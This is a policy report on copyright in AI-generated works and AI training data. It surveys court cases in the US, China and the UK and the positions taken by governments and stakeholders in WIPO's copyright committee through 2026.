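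Jason Allen is challenging that position in a Colorado federal court. Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, Allen argues that more than 600 prompts must amount to originality and that the software is a tool like a camera. He relies on an 1884 Supreme Court decision that protected a photograph. The photographer in that case had posed the sitter and arranged the lighting, and Allen has to show that his prompts gave him comparable control over the picture. The number of prompts alone does not show this. In January 2026 the Office asked the court to rule in its favour, and the case was still undecided in July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared.

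**China.** In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided the case Zhu presided over. A man had used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. A blogger then used it without permission to illustrate a poem. The court found that the man had made personal aesthetic choices by selecting and ordering prompts, setting parameters and adjusting the result. It treated him as the author and awarded him 500 yuan (roughly $70) and an apology.

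Later Chinese rulings have been less generous than this one. A court in Changshu protected a picture of a heart-shaped balloon that its maker had generated with Midjourney and edited in Photoshop, but held that a company could build a real balloon based on the same idea. A court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because the designer had no adequate record of how successive choices had shaped them. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim from a user who could offer only a later reconstruction of the process. A Chinese user therefore has a good chance of protection if they keep their prompts and drafts.

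**United Kingdom.** Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". For a chatbot's output, that could be the user or the developer. In 2006 the High Court held that the author of the images shown during a video game was the programmer, not the player, but a player has much less influence over the screen than someone writing detailed prompts has over a chatbot's output. It is also unclear how a work with no human author can meet the usual test of originality, which requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation. The government began consulting on the rule in December 2024 and has since favoured removing it, but that requires legislation and the rule remains in the Act.

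Ukraine adopted a separate right for AI-generated works, an option WIPO had listed in 2020. Since January 2023, its copyright law has protected "non-original objects" that a program generates without a person's direct participation, if they differ from similar existing objects. The law grants economic rights in these objects but no moral rights. If a person uses the program as a tool to create something original, ordinary copyright applies instead.

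### A prompted image copied abroad

Suppose a designer in Shanghai uses carefully chosen prompts to generate a poster image, publishes it in China and keeps every draft. A Chinese court finds that she is its author. A California company then copies the image and sells prints, and she sues in California.

The Californian court applies American law, and national treatment requires it to treat the designer as it would an American who had typed the same prompts. In the Copyright Office's view, that American would have no copyright, so the designer would have none either. The United States has no duty to enforce the copyright that the Chinese court recognised.

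Even if she persuaded an American court to use Chinese law to decide who the author is, owning the work under that law would be of little use without an American copyright to infringe. American courts do sometimes use the law of a work's home country to decide who owns it. A federal appeals court in New York did so for Russian newspaper articles in 1998, but it applied American law to infringement.

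The ban on formalities helps the designer a little. An American must normally apply to register a work, and get an answer from the Copyright Office, before suing over it. She can sue without doing this because her image was first published abroad, but she still has to prove human authorship. Her position would be much better if she had started from her own sketch or repainted part of the picture, since she could then sue over copying of the parts she drew or painted.

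An American artist suing in China would do better. Article 5(2) of Berne makes protection abroad "independent of the existence of protection in the country of origin", so an artist in Colorado whose work the Copyright Office has refused to register could still sue a copier in Beijing and win under the Chinese test. Both countries would be complying with national treatment, even though China would protect American prompters and the United States would not protect Chinese ones.

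China could complain to the World Trade Organization that the United States was denying the minimum rights guaranteed by the Berne Convention, most of which is incorporated into the WTO's TRIPS agreement. It would have to show that someone who writes prompts is an "author" under the convention. No state has tried this. A holder of Ukraine's 25-year right would have an even weaker claim abroad, because Berne's duties cover authors' works and the Ukrainian right covers objects that do not qualify as authors' works.

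### Arguments for and against protection

Supporters of protection say that people will not invest in AI-generated material, such as an advertising campaign that may take an agency weeks to generate, if competitors can copy it immediately. Opponents reply that most outputs cost so little to make that people will produce them without exclusive rights, and that AI developers already earn money from subscriptions. This reply is convincing for single images but less so for expensive projects such as animated films, although these usually include a script, editing and other human choices that copyright protects anyway.

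Many creators worry about the volume of machine-made work. If each output carried a copyright, a company could generate millions of melodies and use them to threaten songwriters who had written something similar. Copyright does not forbid independent creation, but a songwriter might have to pay a lawyer to prove it. Refusing protection, however, does not keep the material off the market. Deezer said in November 2025 that it was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all deliveries, although most countries offered such tracks no clear copyright. Unprotected music may be more attractive to a shop or a video producer, who can use it without paying. Refusing protection is therefore a reasonable way to prevent nuisance claims, but it does little to protect musicians' incomes.

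The practical objection to a rule based on human input is that someone has to prove that input. CISAC expects some users to add a token human contribution to a generated work so that it qualifies, or to misdescribe how they made it. It also fears that broadcasters and other users would have to report exactly which part of a work they had played. In 2020, WIPO asked whether denying copyright would encourage people to conceal their use of AI, and whether a weaker separate right would do the same. The weaker right probably would, since people could conceal their use of AI to claim protection for life plus 70 years instead of 25 years.

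Chinese courts ask for records of how a work was made, and the US Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial. A careful liar can get past both checks, but courts have always had to decide disputed claims of authorship on imperfect evidence. The burden of proving authorship may also fall on people who used no AI. Article 15 of Berne presumes that the person named on a work is its author unless someone proves otherwise, so an illustrator does not have to produce sketches at the outset. If generated pictures become common enough, defendants will have a reason to challenge that presumption, and illustrators may need to keep their drafts too.

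## The committee's work on generative AI and the positions taken in it

Generative AI came before WIPO's copyright committee through an older complaint about how little streaming services pay musicians. In December 2015 GRULAC, the Latin American and Caribbean group, presented a paper on works used in digital services. The group asked for an analysis of the laws protecting those works, how openly companies report using them, and what the companies pay. The committee has discussed "copyright in the digital environment" under "other matters" ever since, according to WIPO's *Report on the Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights* (2026).

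The Secretariat later presented studies of the digital music market. According to GRULAC, they found standard-form contracts, little transparency, and royalties that were low relative to the platforms' earnings. GRULAC submitted a second paper in 2023 and a draft work plan in 2024. Its campaign was already eight years old when it added AI, which helps explain why it treats AI mostly as a question of payment. GRULAC's *Revised Draft Work Plan on Copyright in the Digital Environment* (2025) argues that WIPO's internet treaties of the 1990s have proved insufficient to deal with large platforms and, more recently, generative AI.

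### The four information sessions

The first session, which Group B had proposed the previous November, was held in April 2024 and dealt with the opportunities and challenges of generative AI for copyright. The International Publishers Association reported that an AI avatar of WIPO's Sylvie Forbin opened the afternoon. The main dispute was over GRULAC's proposal, made earlier that day, to make the digital topic a permanent agenda item. Group B replied that the existing permanent items needed the time. The United States wanted the committee to encourage more countries to join the existing treaties, and to leave local problems to national or regional action.

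In April 2025 the committee heard one panel on training and another on outputs. WIPO suggested that speakers on the training panel explain which rights training involves and how their countries balance the interests that AI development affects. Two days earlier James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for access to knowledge, had given a talk at a side event. Love (2025), in *Copyright and AI*, argued that the subject is "not just about the cultural industries". In a statement published by the Council of the EU, the EU said that generative AI required a proper understanding of a changing technology and market, and backed Group B's call for another session.

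The December 2025 session covered transparency, then licensing and payment. According to the International Publishers Association, Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, explained how generative models work and how they may involve reproductions. He also introduced the licensing panel, whose speakers included an official from South Korea's culture ministry. WIPO asked the panel how licences, payment systems, data ownership and technical measures could give creators a share of the value AI generates.

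AEPO-ARTIS, which represents European performers' collecting societies, asked delegations to stop requesting these sessions, according to WIPO's *Statements* (2025), a compilation of written statements. It pointed out that nine of the first twelve meetings of the WIPO Conversation had been about AI, each lasting two full days, and it wanted the committee to work on GRULAC's plan instead. The best argument for continuing the sessions is that the committee's own delegates, who would have to agree on any text, attend them.

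Governments spoke more in May 2026, when India, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and other countries gave presentations, according to the International Publishers Association. Members agreed to exchange information with each other in a session at SCCR/49. That could be more useful than another expert panel, because officials can ask their counterparts whether an opt-out has led to any licences or what a royalty scheme costs to run.

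### GRULAC's work plan

GRULAC submitted the current version of its plan in October 2025. The first stage would cover contracts and payment in digital markets, the relationship between training and copyright, and the licensing of performers' voices and images. Delegates would also discuss whether national offices should offer voluntary registration for AI-generated works, and whether those works should carry identification marks. The second stage would include a study of which countries earn royalties and which pay them, a review of laws that guarantee creators fair remuneration, and a guide to good practice in using protected works in generative AI.

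Enforcing rights against an AI developer based abroad, one of the topics in the first stage, is hard for any country to handle alone. A Kenyan novelist whose book a company copied in California has to find out about the copying and then pay an American lawyer, a cost that national treatment does not reduce.

GRULAC also wants the digital topic to be a permanent agenda item, a request the Council of the EU traces to the group's 2023 paper. According to the Centre on Knowledge Governance, Brazil complained in May 2026 that the agenda "looks unfit for the current times", and GRULAC wants the topic to get at least as much time as broadcasting and exceptions. Several members refused to add the topic until the committee finishes one of those two.

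Opponents also suspect that the plan would lead to new law. El Salvador, speaking for GRULAC, told the committee that the plan does not seek binding norms. But the written version rules out international legislation only "for the time being", and it proposes that member states develop model law references. The plan's supporters disagree about its aim. AEPO-ARTIS says performers want countries to implement existing treaties properly, not create new ones. The International Affiliation of Writers Guilds, which represents about 64,000 screenwriters, urged delegates to move towards international legislation because it sees no other long-term answer to generative AI.

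A government that does not want a treaty therefore has some reason to be wary, but it would have many chances to stop one later. The objection about time is stronger, because the committee meets for only two weeks a year and GRULAC's list of studies, guides and regional meetings is long.

### Indonesia's royalty instrument

In *Indonesian Proposal for a Legally Binding Instrument on the Governance of Copyright* (October 2025), Indonesia's Ministry of Law proposed international rules on how royalties from digital platforms reach creators. The ministry's main concerns are poorly run collecting societies, streaming services' formulas for dividing revenue, incomplete music databases, and the lower market value of work from developing countries. It cites Colombian figures showing that developing countries paid about $97.9 billion in royalties to advanced economies and received $16.6 billion. Those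 figures cover all kinds of intellectual property, as the ministry acknowledges, so they do not show how much of the gap comes from music.

The proposal barely covers AI. The 2025 paper mentions AI companies' use of news articles as a related problem. In *Projet d'éléments pour un éventuel instrument international sur la gouvernance des redevances* (2026), the revised version for SCCR/48, the ministry adds that AI makes it harder to identify works, credit them and pay for them. It also promises that an instrument would not redefine copyright or regulate technologies. The first rules would cover sound recordings and set common standards for metadata and for explaining how algorithms divide the money.

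If a company licensed a catalogue of Indonesian songs to train a music generator, better metadata could help the fee reach the right songwriters. But Indonesia's proposed instrument would not determine whether the company needed a licence. This may make the proposal easier for governments to accept, since they can support accurate royalty records without taking a position on whether training requires a licence.

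Pakistan supported the proposal in December 2025, and Qatar supported studying it further. Reactions in May 2026 were mixed, according to the International Publishers Association. Indonesia first asked for a legally binding instrument but now presents a list of elements for discussion. RRI's *Indonesia Pushes Global Royalty Governance Reform at WIPO* (2026) reported that the country planned to host a forum on the subject in Bali in October.

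### The study on AI training

The committee made its only decision on the substance of GRULAC's plan at SCCR/47. It asked the Secretariat for a study of "policy or regulatory approaches to the relationship between AI training and copyright", which was also to cover practices on authorisation, enforcement and compensation. WIPO's summary records the condition that preparing the study "does not imply any commitment on the Work Plan". Delegations negotiated into the early hours of 6 December 2025, although the main obstacle was the pair of studies on audiovisual authors and performers, according to *WIPO SCCR 47 Ends with Some Progress After Another Late Night*.

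The condition let both sides agree. GRULAC got the first piece of its plan, and in its closing statement it said it hoped the committee would approve the rest at the next session. Delegations that dislike the plan can read the study and still reject everything else. They also got a narrower study, which leaves out the licensing of voices and images and the registration of AI-generated works. The committee's request uses "approaches" instead of "solutions", the word in the English version of GRULAC's plan, and so does not imply that there is a problem to solve.

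In May 2026 Gervais described the intended scope of the work, now titled the Scoping Study on AI Training and Copyright. The International Publishers Association reported that the authors were in place by then and that Gervais hoped to present the study at SCCR/49. According to WIPO, members agreed to set aside time at that session for "substantial discussions" of the study, but they agreed only to continue discussing the work plan. Neither the finished study nor the outcome of SCCR/49 was readily available on 5 December 2026, the day after the session was due to end.

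### What governments want

Much of the resistance to GRULAC is about what the committee should do first. The EU wants tangible progress on broadcasting and exceptions before any new permanent item. According to WIPO's record, the Central European and Baltic group said in April 2024 that AI had made the digital topic too large to add until the committee finished its work on broadcasting or exceptions. By July 2025 the group was "carefully analyzing" the proposals, according to *Excerpts from Delegation Statements on the SCCR at the 2025 General Assembly*.

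Broadcasting has been on the agenda since 1998, so AI could wait a long time. The EU and the Central European and Baltic group support a permanent agenda item on the artist's resale right, which pays artists a share when their works are resold. This support suggests that the length of the agenda is not their only objection.

The EU also has less need of a WIPO rule than many countries. It already lets rightsholders opt out of commercial mining, and its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. In its statement for the May 2026 session (Council of the EU, 2026), the EU again welcomed an exchange of views on the digital topic. Other countries are copying EU law without a treaty. Ukraine told the committee in December 2025 that it had drafted mining exceptions based on the EU's, partly to help develop its first large national language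 model. A separate Ukrainian bill would require consent for AI-generated copies of a person's voice or image, and a visible label on synthetic content.

**The United States** prefers existing treaties and national solutions at WIPO, but it has promoted its view of training elsewhere. CNA's *US urges G20 countries to allow AI training on creators' work* (2026) reports that on 2 September 2026, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, the US urged member countries to develop rules on how AI companies use copyrighted material. According to the headline, the US wanted those rules to allow training. This is consistent with its position at WIPO, because countries could each adopt permissive laws without negotiating a treaty.

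For American developers, similar laws abroad would reduce the risk of lawsuits and let them train in more places. The case for them is weaker in a country with many musicians and no large AI company, which would give up possible licence fees and still pay foreign firms for access to the models. It might gain from cheaper AI tools or local start-ups, but the G20 request gives it no share of the revenue. GRULAC's proposed study of royalty flows would at least measure the existing imbalance.

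The African Group has concentrated on exceptions, which it wants to advance together with the broadcasting treaty. The South Centre reported that, under the digital topic, the group has pressed for the study of how audiovisual performers are paid. The group's exceptions text could still affect AI through research and the three-step test. The International Publishers Association and the African Publishers Network object that broader exceptions would move value from Africa to the world's largest corporations. They say education makes up 70 to 95% of publishing in Africa. Their objection would be strong against an exception open to commercial developers, but much weaker against one limited to schools, libraries and non-commercial research.

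China sent a speaker to the information sessions for the 2025 panel on outputs. India presented in May 2026, after its government committee had proposed a statutory licence. In principle, India's model would give creators more money than the American one but less control than the European one. It would not give authors a way to keep their work out of AI altogether.

### Creators and publishers

Creators' organisations agree that developers should pay for training but disagree about how to secure the money. CISAC, the confederation of authors' societies, wants developers to ask permission, pay, and disclose what they use. A forecast it commissioned in 2024 estimated that generative AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue at risk by 2028. The consultants assumed that the rules would not change. Their figures are predictions, so they are a reason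 for concern but not proof of harm, and certainly not a basis for setting a royalty.

Performers have a particular reason to want a right to remuneration as well as a right of refusal. Many have already transferred their exclusive rights to a record company or film producer, which would sign any licence with an AI developer and receive the fee. A separate right to remuneration could send part of the money directly to the performer. The International Federation of Musicians told the committee that performers cannot rely on the market or on contracts to get fair pay. FIAPF, which represents film producers, replied in the same debate that films need large, risky investments, and that studies of pay should consider whether the whole production is viable. Performers and producers would have the same disagreement if WIPO took up payment for training.

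Screenwriters also want the committee to keep machine learning out of any exception for libraries and archives, because they fear that a company could use a library's collection to train a commercial model. The fear is reasonable, but a ban on all machine learning would go too far. It would stop an archive from training a small program to read nineteenth-century handwriting, which takes no work from a living screenwriter. A limit on commercial use, including commercial use of the resulting dataset, would address the problem more precisely.

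Publishers mostly want governments to enforce existing rights. STM, the association of academic publishers, complained that the chair's 2025 text on exceptions treated new technology only as a reason for more exceptions. It wanted delegates to consider the risk of mass use of works "without consent, compensation, or credit". The International Publishers Association says current treaty provisions on exceptions are sufficient. This position suits large publishers, which can license whole catalogues and afford to sue. A small publisher in Nairobi has the same rights but may never learn that a foreign developer copied its books, so mandatory disclosure would probably help it more than another statement that copyright applies.

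IFRRO, the federation of organisations that license the copying of books, articles and images, published a study of AI's effects on text and images in October 2026. Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026) names Eleonora Rosati, a law professor, as the report's author. The report combines legal and market analysis with a worldwide survey of nearly 2,000 respondents, according to Albanese (2026), in *IFRRO Releases New Study on AI, Copyright Issues*. The sample is a respectable size, but how respondents were recruited matters more, because people who have lost work to AI have more reason to respond. IFRRO also has an interest in the findings, since its members could collect the fees if collective licences for training became common. Governments should not dismiss the study for that reason, but they should compare it with evidence on actual licence income.

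### Libraries and AI developers

Libraries and researchers want to use works without permission for research, preservation and teaching, including across borders. EIFL, which works with libraries in developing countries, and the A2K Coalition would like an international instrument on copyright exceptions, though not necessarily a treaty. The Society of American Archivists told the committee that people need authentic records online as generative AI spreads misinformation in search results, and that archives cannot digitise and share those records internationally without clear exceptions.

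Writers answer that someone has to pay for research collections. The European Writers' Council, which represents more than 260,000 writers, objected that the chair's text favoured unpaid uses, and said that libraries also take part in markets. The objection has some force for recent novels and textbooks, but little for the unpublished letters and official records that fill many archives, because nobody was selling licences to them.

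AI developers want different things from copyright law. The French company Pleias, which spoke at the April 2025 session, trains models on public-domain and openly licensed material, so it has little need for an exception. OpenAI and Google do need one, and in submissions to the White House in March 2025, both asked the US government to defend fair use. Google also supported exceptions for text and data mining. OpenAI wanted the government to shape international discussions on copyright so that other countries could not impose their rules on American firms. Google opposed disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets.

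The developers' strongest argument is that no company can negotiate with the owner of every web page, and that a rule requiring it would favour the few firms rich enough to buy the largest catalogues. But a collective or statutory licence would avoid individual negotiation without making training free. The trade-secret argument has a similar weakness, since a developer could tell an author whether a particular book was in the training data without publishing the whole list.
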